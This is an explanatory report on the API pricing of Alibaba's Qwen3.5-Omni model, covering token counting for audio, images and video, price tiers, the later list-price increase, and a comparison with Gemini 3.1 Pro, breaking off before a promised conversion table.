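# Qwen3.5-Omni: API pricing and availability on Alibaba Cloud Model Studio and Qwen Chat

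## What Alibaba offered in March 2026

Qwen3.5-Omni is an AI model that takes text, images, audio and video as input and answers in text or speech. The Chinese technology company Alibaba released it on 30 March 2026 as the latest in its Qwen family of models. Software developers could call it through Model Studio, a paid service of the company's cloud division, Alibaba Cloud, and anyone else could try it free on the Qwen Chat website. The day after the release, Wallstreetcn's *Qwen3.5-Omni In-Depth Experience* (2026), a hands-on review from a Chinese financial news outlet, gave the price as less than 0.8 yuan (about 12 US cents) per million input tokens, under a tenth of the price of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

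Qwen3.5-Omni's successor, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, went live on 18 September 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash* (2026), a news item on the Chinese portal ifeng. Alibaba Cloud recommends the newer model for text output but still recommends Qwen3.5-Omni for speech in *Qwen-Omni*, its developer guide on Model Studio.

### Omnimodal models, tokens and the API

A modality is a kind of content, such as text, image, audio or video. An omnimodal model takes all four and answers in text or speech. eWeek's *Qwen3.5-Omni Debuts as Alibaba's Most Advanced Multimodal AI Model Yet* gives the example of one system processing a video call, a document, a voice note and a photo together. Previously, a business with many recordings had to link several programs. One transcribed the speech, another described the pictures, a language model worked on the resulting text, and a speech synthesiser read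 the answer aloud. Wallstreetcn describes such chains as expensive, with many points of failure.

Qwen3.5-Omni still has two main parts, but Alibaba trained them to work as one. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) calls them the Thinker and the Talker. The Thinker takes in every modality and generates text. The Talker generates speech from that text and from the Thinker's internal representation of the input.

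The system converts all input into tokens before the Thinker processes it, and Alibaba bills customers by the token. A token can be a piece of text, a slice of sound or a patch of an image. The text vocabulary has grown from 150,000 tokens in the previous generation to 250,000. The Qwen team reports that this makes encoding 10 to 60% more efficient in most languages, so the same text now takes fewer tokens. Audio uses one token for about every 160 milliseconds, or 6.25 tokens a second, even during silence.

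Developers reach the model through an API, and Alibaba Cloud bills for the requests their software sends. Each request contains the text or recording and a key that identifies the account, and the answer comes back with a count of input and output tokens. The Japanese edition of Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Omni* gives an example with 207 text tokens of input and 103 tokens of output. The output included 20 text tokens and 83 audio tokens, so speaking the short answer took about four times as many tokens as writing it.

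Developers call the API through Model Studio, known in Chinese as Bailian. They need a workspace there and a key from the right region, because the API addresses differ between regions. Qwen Chat, at chat.qwen.ai, is free and requires neither. Users can type, talk or upload a file and read the reply, which suits someone with a question about one video. A company that wants to process ten thousand clips overnight has to use the API. The 0.8 yuan price applies only to API customers.

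### The announcement

According to CnTechPost's *Alibaba unveils upgraded AI with video coding, voice cloning*, Alibaba's statement of 30 March listed three sizes of the model: Plus, Flash and Light. All three were "Instruct" versions, which follow a user's instructions. Plus is the flagship, and Flash is much smaller and faster. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* includes results for Plus and Flash but omits Light.

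Qwen3.5-Omni has a 256K-token context, so one request can hold about 256,000 tokens, according to the Qwen team's blog post, which Analytics Vidhya's *Qwen3.5-Omni is here! Scaling up to a Native Omni-modal AGI* summarises. The team said this was enough for more than 10 hours of audio, or more than 400 seconds of 720p video with sound at one frame per second.

The limits of ten hours of audio and 400 seconds of video both reflect the size of the context window. Ten hours of audio at 6.25 tokens per second comes to 225,000 tokens, which fills most of the context and leaves some room for instructions and an answer. If 400 seconds of video fills the same space, each second takes up to 640 tokens, roughly a hundred times as many as a second of audio, and nearly all of the difference comes from the images.

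In practice, Alibaba Cloud limits Qwen3.5-Omni's input to three hours of audio or one hour of video. The audio limit is far below the announced ten hours. An hour of video is much longer than 400 seconds and can fit in 256,000 tokens only at a lower resolution or with fewer frames, since that leaves about 71 tokens per second. A shop checking a four-hour live stream would have to split the recording into at least four parts.

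The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* lists 113 languages and dialects for speech recognition and 36 for speech synthesis, although its abstract claims "human-like emotional nuance" in only ten. Wallstreetcn counted 47 built-in multilingual voices and 8 more for dialects. Alibaba separately prices a realtime version for live voice or video conversation, where delay matters most. The Qwen team calculates that Plus begins a spoken reply 435 milliseconds after audio input and 651 milliseconds after video, while Flash takes 235 and 426. By the same calculation, Plus takes almost two seconds to start replying to video when eight conversations are running at once.

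The team reported that Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus achieved the best results to date on 215 audio and audio-visual tests. The total is high partly because they counted speech recognition and translation tests separately for each language. They placed Plus ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on audio and about level with it on video with sound. These results do not apply to Flash or Light.

The launch coverage focused on business uses, especially for sellers who work with video. Shopifreaks' *Alibaba releases Qwen3.5-Omni as a proprietary model* (2026) listed video captioning and live streaming among the intended uses. Wallstreetcn tested the model on a viral TikTok sales video recruiting merchants for Yiwu, a wholesale trading city in eastern China. The model analyzed the clip's opening hook, order of selling points, subtitles and timing of the call to action, among other elements. The reviewers then asked for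 a script on the same pattern for a T-shirt factory, and the model wrote one that opened with somebody stretching a shirt. They also suggested using the model to find exaggerated claims in recorded sales streams, with a timestamp and evidence for each.

### The wording of the price claim

In a passage about Alibaba's commercial strategy, Wallstreetcn gave the price in brackets as "less than 0.8 RMB per million input Tokens" (RMB is another name for the yuan), followed by "less than 1/10th of Gemini-3.1 Pro". It did not specify whether the price was for Plus, Flash or Light, or what kind of input it covered. CnTechPost's account of Alibaba's statement gave no price for the model.

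English-language launch coverage is not always reliable on numbers. On release day, GMT8 Press (2026) gave the training data as over 1 billion hours of audio and video, ten times the figure in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*. But the 0.8 yuan figure is unlikely to be a similar error, because Alibaba had already used it to promote another model six weeks earlier. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.5-Plus, Undercutting Gemini 3 Pro on Cost* (2026) reported that Alibaba released Qwen3.5-Plus on 16 February at 0.8 yuan per million tokens and called that about one-eighteenth of the cost of Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison for Qwen3.5-Omni used a different fraction and a different version of Gemini.

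The quality claims were about Plus, but the sentence in Wallstreetcn does not specify which model size the price applies to. It therefore does not establish that a model on the level of Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than a tenth as much, though that may be true and readers of both claims would naturally conclude it.

The missing input type matters more, since Alibaba charged different rates for different modalities at launch. Even at a flat rate of 0.8 yuan per million tokens, an hour of audio (22,500 tokens) would cost about 0.02 yuan, while an hour of 720p video would cost about 1.8 yuan and need nine requests, at the 640 tokens per second that the announced limit implies. Both sums are small, but the hundredfold difference would matter to a platform with millions of clips.

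The input price doesn't cover the tokens that the model generates, which are priced separately. The tasks that the launch coverage praised most generate a lot of them. According to Wallstreetcn, Alibaba's documentation recommends a three-part output for audio and video: a storyline with timestamps, a list of all on-screen text, and a full transcript with each speaker's identity, accent, tone and emotion. This output is long when the recording is long and has a lot of speech.

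In the Japanese edition of its guide, Alibaba Cloud recommends Qwen3.5-Omni for long videos, meeting summaries, captions and content moderation. Despite the model's low price, the company recommends the previous generation, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, for short videos and for customers who need to watch their costs.

### Prices in the Chinese market that spring

On 18 March, twelve days before the launch, Alibaba Cloud announced price increases of up to 34%, which heise online's *Alibaba Cloud increases prices by up to 34 percent* dates to 18 April. It cited global demand for AI and rising hardware costs. Caixin Global's *Alibaba, Tencent Hike Cloud Prices as AI Boom Drives Up Hardware Costs* (2026) called this a shift for an industry that had been cutting prices to win market share. The increases applied to computing services, not to the new model, although CnTechPost covered both in the same article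 and a quick reader could easily have confused them. TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud raises AI computing and storage prices by up to 34%* (2026) lists accelerator cards such as the T-Head Zhenwu 810E, up 5 to 34%, and a file storage product, up about 30%. Cheng (2026), in *Cloud providers seen pushing up AI service rates*, lists the same two, and heise online adds databases. None of these is a model API, so the notice did not raise the price of sending requests to Qwen3.5-Omni, though a company renting Alibaba's chips to run its own model would pay more from 18 April. TechNode, relaying the Chinese news agency Cailian Press, also reported that Alibaba Cloud was shifting scarce computing capacity to services that sell tokens, which include model APIs, after the fastest quarter of growth in Model Studio's history.

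Other companies were raising their API prices. Zhipu, a Chinese rival, had raised its prices by up to 100% in February, according to CnTechPost. Jiemian's *Alibaba, Baidu raise AI service prices as computing demand climbs* reported that Tencent Cloud had moved its platform for building AI agents to usage-based pricing, which made some models more than 400% more expensive. Next to these increases, 0.8 yuan looks like a deliberate choice to sell tokens cheaply. Wallstreetcn saw the low price as groundwork for the AI agents that Alibaba Token Hub, a new business group directly under chief executive Eddie Wu, wanted to sell to companies. OODA Loop's *Alibaba's New Multimodal AI Model is Not Open-Source* said Alibaba had kept the model proprietary, unlike its predecessor, to earn more from business customers. The two explanations are compatible, because a low opening price attracts customers,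 and closed weights prevent them from taking the same model to a cheaper host if the price later rises.

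## How a request is billed

The advertised 0.8 yuan was the lowest of four rates that Zhidx, a Chinese technology news site, reported for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus at launch. These rates applied to requests of up to 128,000 input tokens. The *Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus* entry on lmlearning.cn, a Chinese directory of AI models, lists the same four rates.

| Kind of token | Launch price of Plus, yuan per million tokens | Multiple of the advertised rate |
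|---|---|---|
| Text, image and video input | 0.8 | 1 |
| Audio input | 4.96 | 6.2 |
| Text output | 9.6 | 12 |
| Speech output, with its text | 61.322 | 77 |

The first row is almost certainly the price that Wallstreetcn reported. If so, its claim applied to Plus and covered text, images and video frames, but not audio. Wallstreetcn's "less than" was also imprecise, because the rate was exactly 0.8.

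The advertised rate doesn't cover audio tokens, which cost about six times as much. This matters because many customers want an omnimodal model to listen to recordings. Output costs even more, as it does with most language models, which can process a whole request at once but have to generate the answer one token at a time.

An English repost of the Zhidx article gives the four prices in dollars, but they are in yuan. An input price of $0.80 would have been about seven times the price Wallstreetcn reported on 31 March. LLM Reference's *Qwen3.5-Omni Plus* (2026), a page in another model directory, lists $0.40 for input and $4.80 for output, half the repost's dollar figures. The directory's prices are probably for regions outside China, where prices tend to be higher. For example, Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing*, the company's standard price list, lists the text model Qwen3.5-Plus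 at 0.8 yuan in Beijing and 2.936 yuan (a little over $0.40) in Singapore. If so, the launch prices in the table apply to the Beijing region.

Flash has its own, lower rates. On the later price list, each of them is about a third of the rate for Plus.

### Counting sound

Alibaba Cloud prices Qwen3.5-Omni per million tokens, so the cost of a recording depends on how many tokens it contains. Each second of audio input counts as 7 tokens, and each second of speech the model generates counts as 12.5. Audio shorter than a second counts as a full second. An hour of audio input comes to 25,200 tokens, and an hour of generated speech to 45,000.

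The input figure is 12% higher than the 6.25 tokens a second in the Qwen team's technical report. The difference is too small to matter for most customers, but cost estimates should use the billing rule.

Earlier models used far more tokens for the same audio. Alibaba Cloud's documentation of 31 March lists 12.5 tokens a second for Qwen3-Omni-Flash and 25 for the older Qwen-Omni-Turbo, or 45,000 and 90,000 tokens for an hour of audio. A customer who compared only the prices per million tokens would miss this difference. At the same token price, an hour of audio costs 44% less with Qwen3.5-Omni than with Qwen3-Omni-Flash, and 72% less than with Qwen-Omni-Turbo.

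At seven tokens a second, the announced ten hours of audio still fits into the context, but leaves only about 4,000 tokens for the question and the answer. Some versions reserve more room for the answer. Qwen's product page for the realtime version of Flash lists a context of about 262,000 tokens but a maximum input of 196,600, enough for 7.8 hours of audio. So even without Alibaba Cloud's three-hour limit on recordings, the ten-hour figure seems to describe the size of the context rather than the length of a recording that a customer could send.

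### Counting pictures and video

For images, Alibaba Cloud counts one token for each square of 32 by 32 pixels. It rounds both sides of the picture to a multiple of 32 and adds two tokens to the total:

image tokens = (height ÷ 32) × (width ÷ 32) + 2

A screenshot of 1,280 by 720 pixels becomes a grid of 40 by 22 squares and counts as 882 tokens. At the launch price, a thousand such screenshots cost about 0.7 yuan.

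Alibaba Cloud shrinks larger pictures to keep them within about 1,280 tokens, so small print may be lost. A 12-megapixel phone photo (4,000 by 3,000 pixels) comes to 1,232 tokens, only 40% more than the screenshot. The current documentation also describes a high-resolution setting with a limit of 16,384 tokens. At that setting, the same photo uses 11,752 tokens, more than nine times as many.

Video has two parts, and Alibaba Cloud bills them separately: the pictures at the rate for video and the soundtrack at the rate for audio. For the pictures, Qwen's *Pay-as-you-go pricing for API usage* gives the basic rule, which is the number of sampled frames times the tokens per frame. The details are in a short program that Alibaba Cloud publishes for estimating the count. It takes two frames from each second of video, up to 2,048 frames in total, and counts each pair of frames as one:

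video tokens = (frames ÷ 2) × (height ÷ 32) × (width ÷ 32) + 2

The program also limits each frame to 640 squares and all the pairs together to 180,224 tokens. When a video is too long for that total, the program shrinks every frame.

A 720p frame, at 1,280 by 720 pixels, exceeds the limit of 640 squares, so the program reduces it to 1,056 by 576 pixels, or 33 squares by 18. Each second of a short 720p clip uses 594 tokens for the pictures and 7 for the sound. The program reduces 1080p frames to the same size, so filming in higher resolution does not raise the bill. Filming upright does not raise it either.

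At 601 tokens per second of video, 256,000 tokens cover 426 seconds, which is consistent with the 400 seconds given in the launch announcement. The announcement's figure is based on one frame per second. The program takes two frames per second but counts each pair as one, so the totals match.

In practice the API would process a 400-second video with fewer tokens than this, because the limit of 180,224 begins to shrink the frames after about 4 minutes and 40 seconds. The formula gives these counts for 720p video with sound:

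| Length | Frames taken | Frame size in pixels | Tokens for pictures | Tokens for sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 120 | 1,056 × 576 | 35,642 | 420 | 36,062 |
| 3 minutes | 360 | 1,056 × 576 | 106,922 | 1,260 | 108,182 |
| 400 seconds | 800 | 896 × 480 | 168,002 | 2,800 | 170,802 |
| 50 minutes | 2,048 | 544 × 288 | 156,674 | 21,000 | 177,674 |
| 1 hour | 2,048 | 544 × 288 | 156,674 | 25,200 | 181,874 |

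The table's figures are based on limits in the current documentation. The 31 March edition already gave the audio rate of 7 tokens a second, but its video program included limits only for older models, with a maximum of 128 frames. The table is correct for launch only if Alibaba Cloud applied the current limits from the start. It probably did, since the March edition already allowed 2,048 frames when a developer sent a video to Qwen3.5-Omni as a list of images.

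The 50-minute row corresponds to a real test by Zhidx, which used a television episode of that length. At the full 594 tokens a second, the frames alone would have taken about 1.8 million tokens, seven times the context limit. The episode fits only because the program takes one frame about every 1.5 seconds and shrinks each to less than a fifth of its original area. With the full soundtrack, the model can probably still follow the plot, but it could miss a brief gesture between frames or be unable to read small text on the screen.

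Beyond 17 minutes, the number of picture tokens stops growing, and each extra minute adds only 420 tokens of sound. Longer videos therefore cost less per minute, but the model also gets fewer pictures of each minute. A developer who wants more detail can cut the episode into three-minute clips and send them separately, which would use about eleven times as many picture tokens.

### Price tiers

Alibaba used price tiers, and the launch prices applied to requests with up to 128,000 input tokens. Alibaba Cloud sets a request's tier by its total input tokens and charges that tier's price for every token in the request, including those below the tier's threshold.

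For example, input to Qwen3.5-Plus in Beijing costs 0.8 yuan per million tokens in requests of up to 128,000 tokens, 2 yuan in requests of up to 256,000, and 4 yuan above that. A request with exactly 128,000 input tokens costs 0.10 yuan before the answer, and one more token raises this to 0.26 yuan. The output price also rises at this threshold, from 4.8 to 12 yuan per million tokens, however short the answer is.

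For Qwen3.5-Omni, the threshold affected video much more than audio. A three-hour audio recording, the longest allowed, has 75,600 tokens, which is well within the lowest tier. To exceed that tier, a request would need more than five hours of audio combined from several files, or about three and a half minutes of 720p video at the default settings.

The 50-minute episode was therefore too long for the advertised rate, even with its frames shrunk. If Plus had the same price tiers as Qwen3.5-Plus, its image tokens would have cost 2 yuan per million instead of 0.8. Cutting the episode in half would not have helped, because each half would still have produced 156,674 image tokens.

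Developers can keep longer videos in the lowest price tier by requesting smaller frames. For quick, cheap reviews, Alibaba Cloud's March documentation recommends a maximum of 230,400 pixels per frame (640 by 360). By the formula above, that reduces a second of 720p video to 220 tokens, plus those for sound, so a clip can run for a little over nine minutes before the higher price applies. Alibaba Cloud's later price list has no tiers for Qwen3.5-Omni, but its rates are higher.

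### Spoken answers

When the realtime version of Qwen3.5-Omni answers in speech, Alibaba Cloud charges for the audio but not for the text transcript. Qwen's product page for Flash lists the same rule next to the price of speech. With the successor's realtime version, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime, customers pay for both.

The ordinary version probably follows the same rule as the realtime one, since its price table uses the same "Text + audio" heading for speech. Alibaba Cloud gives an example of a short spoken answer with 20 text tokens and 83 audio tokens. At the launch prices of Plus, its 6.6 seconds of speech cost 0.0051 yuan. Charging for the transcript as well would have added 4% to that price at the ordinary text rate, or 24% at the speech rate. A company planning a voice assistant can check how it is charged by comparing its first invoice with the token counts that the API returns.

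Qwen3.5-Omni customers also do not pay for hidden reasoning. Some models write a chain of thought before answering, and the provider charges for it as output. Qwen3.5-Omni has no such mode, but its successor, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, uses one by default. In Alibaba Cloud's example for the newer model, a summary of a short recording took 469 output tokens, of which 416 were reasoning and 53 were the summary. The number of output tokens is easier to predict with Qwen3.5-Omni because it depends only on the length of the answer.

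### The bill for an hour of audio

Suppose that a company sends Plus an hour-long recording with 100 tokens of instructions and asks for a summary of about 750 English words. In writing, that is roughly 1,000 tokens. Read aloud at 150 words a minute, it takes five minutes, or 3,750 audio tokens. At the launch prices, and assuming that the transcript of a spoken answer is free, the two bills look like this:

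| Item | Tokens | Yuan per million | Written summary, yuan | Spoken summary, yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording (audio input) | 25,200 | 4.96 | 0.1250 | 0.1250 |
| Instructions (text input) | 100 | 0.8 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Written summary (text output) | 1,000 | 9.6 | 0.0096 | – |
| Spoken summary (speech output) | 3,750 | 61.322 | – | 0.2300 |
| Total | | | 0.1347 | 0.3550 |

The recording makes up 93% of the first bill. The advertised rate applies only to the instructions, which cost 0.0001 yuan. If the advertised 0.8 yuan rate had applied to every token, the job would have cost 0.02 yuan, less than a sixth of the actual price.

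In the second bill, five minutes of generated speech cost almost twice as much as the hour-long recording. Generated speech uses more tokens per second than recorded speech, and each token costs about twelve times as much, so each second cost 22 times as much. A spoken answer of 2 minutes and 43 seconds would have cost as much as the whole recording. Companies that only want the information are better off with text, which a person or a cheaper program can read aloud if necessary.

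Longer written answers also make output a larger share of the bill. A full transcript of an hour of continuous English speech, at the same 150 words a minute, has about 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens. It would have cost 0.115 yuan, nearly as much as the recording, and any timestamps or notes on each speaker's tone would have added to that.

Follow-up questions can cost more than either of these choices, because Alibaba Cloud counts the audio again each time a developer sends a question as a new request with the recording attached. Sending ten questions about the same hour of audio in separate requests, with a 1,000-token answer to each, would have cost about 1.35 yuan, compared with 0.22 yuan for all ten in a single request. Caching can reduce the price of repeated input, but Alibaba Cloud's documentation mentions automatic caching only for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash.

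These sums are small for one recording. For a call centre with 10,000 hours of calls, written summaries would have cost about 1,350 yuan and spoken ones about 3,550 yuan. A budget based only on the advertised rate would have been about 210 yuan.

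## How the price changed after launch

By 8 September 2026, Alibaba Cloud listed Plus in Beijing at 7 yuan per million tokens for text, image and video input, almost nine times the 0.8 yuan advertised in March. The other three rates were also much higher than at launch. All four rates were unchanged on 27 November.

| Kind of token (Plus, Beijing) | Launch price, yuan per million | List price, September to November | Multiple |
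|---|---|---|---|
| Text, image and video input | 0.8 | 7 | 8.8 |
| Audio input | 4.96 | 53 | 10.7 |
| Text output | 9.6 | 40 | 4.2 |
| Speech output, with its text | 61.322 | 213 | 3.5 |

The audio input rate rose most, so costs increased most for customers who process recordings. An hour of audio with a written summary of 1,000 tokens cost 0.13 yuan at launch prices and costs 1.38 yuan at the list price. With a five-minute spoken summary instead, the cost rose from 0.36 to 2.14 yuan, a sixfold increase. For the call centre with 10,000 hours of calls, written summaries would now cost about 13,800 yuan instead of 1,350.

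Speech is still the most expensive kind of output. A second of generated speech cost 22 times as much as a second of recorded audio at launch, and now costs about 7 times as much at the list price.

### Launch, list and promotional prices

The launch price is the one news outlets reported when the model came out. The list price is the standard rate on Model Studio's pricing page, and a promotional price is a temporary reduction from it. Alibaba Cloud says the page shows only standard prices and directs customers to the Model Studio console for current promotions. The page does mark a few discounts, such as 20% off the text model Qwen3.7-Plus, but none for Qwen3.5-Omni. Some customers may still have paid less than 7 yuan through a console offer.

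Qwen3.5-Omni also had a promotional price of zero at launch. Alibaba Cloud's *Model list*, updated on 1 April 2026, describes both Plus and Flash as "in preview" and calls to them as "temporarily free" in Beijing and Singapore, apart from fees for any tools the model uses. The page lists token prices for older omnimodal models but not for Plus or Flash.

A developer who sent Plus an hour of audio that day therefore probably paid nothing, rather than the 0.13 yuan implied by the launch prices. The reported prices may have been what Alibaba planned to charge after the preview. The free preview may even have lasted until the 7 yuan price began, in which case nobody ever paid 0.8 yuan. Customers would then have gone from paying nothing to paying nine times the price reported at launch, which is arguably worse than a ninefold increase for a company that had budgeted on the reported price.

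### Singapore and the realtime version

Alibaba Cloud charges more outside mainland China and more for live conversation. The table gives its list prices for these models on 27 November, unchanged since 8 September. The rates for the ordinary versions in the first column also cover video.

| Version and region | Text and image input, yuan per million | Audio input | Text output | Speech output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
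| Plus, Beijing | 7 | 53 | 40 | 213 |
| Plus, Singapore | 10.49 | 82.44 | 62.2 | 329.74 |
| Flash, Beijing | 2.2 | 18 | 13.3 | 72 |
| Flash, Singapore | 3 | 22.48 | 16.49 | 89.18 |
| Plus realtime, Beijing | 10 | 80 | 60 | 300 |
| Plus realtime, Singapore | 15.74 | 123.65 | 92.93 | 464.64 |
| Flash realtime, Beijing | 3.3 | 27 | 20 | 107 |
| Flash realtime, Singapore | 4.12 | 33.72 | 24.73 | 132.65 |

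Plus costs 50 to 56% more in Singapore than in Beijing, and Flash costs 24 to 36% more. In Beijing, the realtime version costs about one and a half times as much as the ordinary one. Light, the third size in Alibaba's launch statement, is on neither price list.

Alibaba apparently set the Singapore prices in dollars, which is why they look odd in yuan. At about 7.49 yuan to the dollar, the four rates for Plus are $1.40, $11, $8.30 and $44. AIMLAPI, which resells access to AI models, lists 1.82 for input and 10.79 for output on its page *Qwen3.5 Omni Plus*. These are exactly 1.3 times the $1.40 and $8.30 rates, so the reseller seems to have added a 30% markup to the new prices.

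### The date of the change

The list price took effect some time between 1 April, when the model was still free, and 8 September. LLM Reference's price tracker page *Qwen3.5-Omni Plus on Alibaba Cloud PAI-EAS*, last refreshed on 4 May, still listed $0.40 per million input tokens and $4.80 per million output tokens, which suggests that the change came after early May.

These were probably the launch prices for Singapore, since the output price is exactly 12 times the input price, the same ratio as in Beijing at launch. If the tracker is right, Singapore prices rose by a factor of 3.5 for text, image and video input and 1.7 for text output, much less than in Beijing.

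The tracker is weak evidence for the date, though. Trackers can keep showing an old price for weeks after a change, and this one lists the model under PAI-EAS, a different Alibaba Cloud service from Model Studio. It also gives a price for a period when the model may still have been free.

Alibaba Cloud does post notices about changes of this kind. In a 2025 notice, *Service Upgrade*, it told users of the text model Qwen-Plus that requests above 256,000 tokens would move to tiered pricing, while the price of shorter ones would stay the same. It gave them 30 days before a related default setting changed and named an earlier version they could switch to. The company also announced a January 2026 upgrade of the older omnimodal model in its *Update Notice for Qwen3-Omni-Flash and Qwen3-Omni-Flash-Realtime Models*.

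No similar notice about the price of Qwen3.5-Omni has been found in Chinese or English, so no official date or reason for the change is known. A notice may still exist, perhaps in the console or an email to customers. Alibaba may also have treated the change as the end of a free preview rather than a price increase, and announced it differently or not at all.

Customers could not avoid the new price by staying on an older version. Model Studio lets developers request a fixed version of a model by its date, so that its behaviour does not change unexpectedly. In April, the fixed version of Plus was the one dated 15 March 2026, and it is listed at the same 7 yuan in both later price lists. An upgrade therefore cannot explain the higher price, since customers who had chosen that version were still getting the March model.

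### Possible reasons

Alibaba may have set a low launch price to attract developers, intending to raise it later. The free preview fits this explanation. So does a March guide in which Alibaba Cloud recommended the older Qwen3-Omni-Flash to customers who need to watch their costs, even though Plus was then cheaper for any request that included images, sound or video. The recommendation makes more sense if Alibaba Cloud already expected Plus to cost several times as much, but it may simply have assumed that an older, smaller model would be cheaper. Alibaba described the free access as temporary, but it is not clear that it ever said the same of the 0.8 yuan price.

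Alibaba Cloud raised its prices for computing services by up to 34% in April, but an increase of that size would have raised Qwen3.5-Omni's price from 0.8 yuan to 1.07, not to 7. Other models on the platform kept their prices. Alibaba introduced Qwen3.5-Plus at 0.8 yuan in February, according to Caixin Global, and still charged that for requests of up to 128,000 tokens in November. If computing costs were the reason for the increase, they must have been specific to Qwen3.5-Omni. A model that processes hours of sound and video may be much more expensive to run than Alibaba first estimated, but the company has not published any figures.

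A billing redesign may explain part of the increase. The launch price had tiers, while the later list has a single rate for requests of any length. A flat rate has to cover long requests as well as short ones, so it would be higher than the lowest tier. If the launch tiers matched those of Qwen3.5-Plus, a long video would have cost 2 yuan per million image tokens, and its price would have risen 3.5-fold rather than 8.8-fold. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even the highest tier of Qwen3.5-Plus costs 4 yuan, still below the new rate, and it applies only to requests too long for Qwen3.5-Omni.

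Alibaba may also have changed which model it based the price on. At launch, Plus had the same input price as Qwen3.5-Plus and exactly twice its output price, as if Alibaba had started from the text model and added a charge for sound. Speech output cost 77 times as much as text input. On the later list it costs 30 times as much, which is close to the ratio of 35 for Qwen3-Omni-Flash. The ratios for audio input and text output also moved closer to that model's.

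### The price of the previous generation

Qwen3-Omni-Flash is a useful comparison because its price did not change. The April list is in dollars and the November list is in yuan, but every rate matches at about 6.98 yuan to the dollar. In Beijing, it costs 1.8 yuan per million tokens for text input, 3.3 for images and video, 15.8 for audio and 62.6 for speech output. Text output costs 12.7 yuan, or 6.9 if the input is only text.

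The launch price was unusually low compared with these prices. Although Plus was the new flagship, its launch price for images and video was less than a quarter of the older, smaller model's, and its audio price was less than a third. Only the speech prices were close, at 61.3 and 62.6 yuan.

The later list prices look much more like those of a normal successor model. Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash costs 14% more than Qwen3-Omni-Flash for audio input and 15% more for speech output, but a third less for images and video. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus costs about three times as much as Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash, a plausible premium for the larger model.

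Newer models also use fewer tokens for the same audio, so the table compares the cost of one hour of audio input in Beijing, excluding output.

| Model and price | Tokens per hour | Yuan per million | Yuan per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo, list price | 90,000 | 25 | 2.25 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash, list price | 45,000 | 15.8 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, launch price | 25,200 | 4.96 | 0.12 |
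| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, list price | 25,200 | 53 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash, list price | 25,200 | 18 | 0.45 |

Even after the price change, an hour of audio costs 36% less with Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash than with Qwen3-Omni-Flash, despite the new model's higher price per token. At list price, an hour with Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus costs almost twice as much as with Qwen3-Omni-Flash, but less than with Qwen-Omni-Turbo, which Alibaba no longer updates. Customers were worse off only if they wanted Plus or had planned around the launch price.

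### A successor at 0.8 yuan

On 18 September, ten days after the first of the two price lists, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. In Beijing, input cost 0.8 yuan per million tokens, the price advertised for Qwen3.5-Omni in March, but the rate now also covered audio. Output cost 2.7 yuan. There were no price tiers, although the context was about four times as long, at 1M tokens (TechNode, *Alibaba’s Qwen releases Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash with 1M-token context*, 2026). In Singapore, the model costs 1.094 yuan for input and 3.427 yuan for output.

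According to 凤凰网科技, Alibaba said the API price had fallen by more than 98% for an hour of audio input and by more than 93% for an hour of video with sound. The audio figure is correct only if the starting point is the raised list price of Plus. A drop from 53 yuan to 0.8 yuan is a 98.5% cut, assuming both models count the same number of tokens per hour. The cut would be 84% from the launch price of 4.96 yuan and 96% from the list price of Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash.

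The video figure fits the same starting point. An hour of 720p video uses 156,674 tokens for pictures and 25,200 for sound, which cost 2.43 yuan with Plus at its list price and 0.15 yuan with the new model, 94% less. For a short clip the saving is about 89%, because pictures make up more of the bill and their price fell less. Picture tokens are no cheaper than they were at launch.

Comparing the new Flash with the old Plus is reasonable because Alibaba says the new model is better. Alibaba reported that its average score across 30 evaluations was more than 26% higher than that of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, with some of the largest gains in long tasks that require planning and tool use. Alibaba also ranked the new model ahead of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on audio and close to it on video with sound. If these results hold up in their own work, customers who need only written answers have little reason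 to keep paying 7 or 53 yuan.

The saving on output is less certain, because Alibaba Cloud also charges for the new model's reasoning. In the company's example, a 53-token summary used 469 output tokens, which cost 0.0013 yuan. A summary of the same length from Plus would have cost 0.0021 yuan at its list price and 0.0005 yuan at its launch price. The new model's output is therefore 40% cheaper here than Plus's is now, but about two and a half times as expensive as Plus's was supposed to be in March.

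Customers who need speech benefit less from the new price because Alibaba Cloud still directs them to Qwen3.5-Omni. Its speech output costs 213 yuan per million tokens with Plus or 72 yuan with Flash.

The new model's realtime version does generate speech, and is much cheaper. Its prices are almost certainly those in a row of the November list that has no model name. In Beijing, these are 1.5 yuan for text, image and video input, 6 for audio input, 4.5 for text output and 12 for audio output. The audio output price is 4% of the 300 yuan that Alibaba Cloud charges for the realtime version of Plus. The company also bills for the transcript, but this would add only 9% to the cost of the speech in its example of an answer with 20 text tokens and 83 audio tokens. A business that generates a lot of speech could save most of its bill by switching, if it can adapt its software to a live connection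 and is happy with the voices.

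## Whether it cost less than a tenth of Gemini 3.1 Pro

At launch in Beijing, a text, image or video token sent to Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus cost about a seventeenth as much as one sent to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the claim was true of the price quoted in it. Audio tokens cost more than a third as much, and text output cost slightly more than a tenth as much. The known launch prices outside China were well above a tenth of Gemini's, and by November all of the Beijing prices were too.

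The result of a token price comparison also depends on whether a token covers the same amount of content in both models, whether customers can buy both in the same place, and whether the two models do the same job.

### Per token at launch

On 26 March 2026, four days before the launch, Google charged $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For requests of more than 200,000 tokens, the prices were $4 and $18. Gemini 3.1 Pro's input price was the same for text, images, video and audio, according to Google Cloud, while some of Google's cheaper models cost twice as much for audio as for text.

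The table converts Google's prices at about 6.9 yuan to the dollar, roughly the rate at the end of March.

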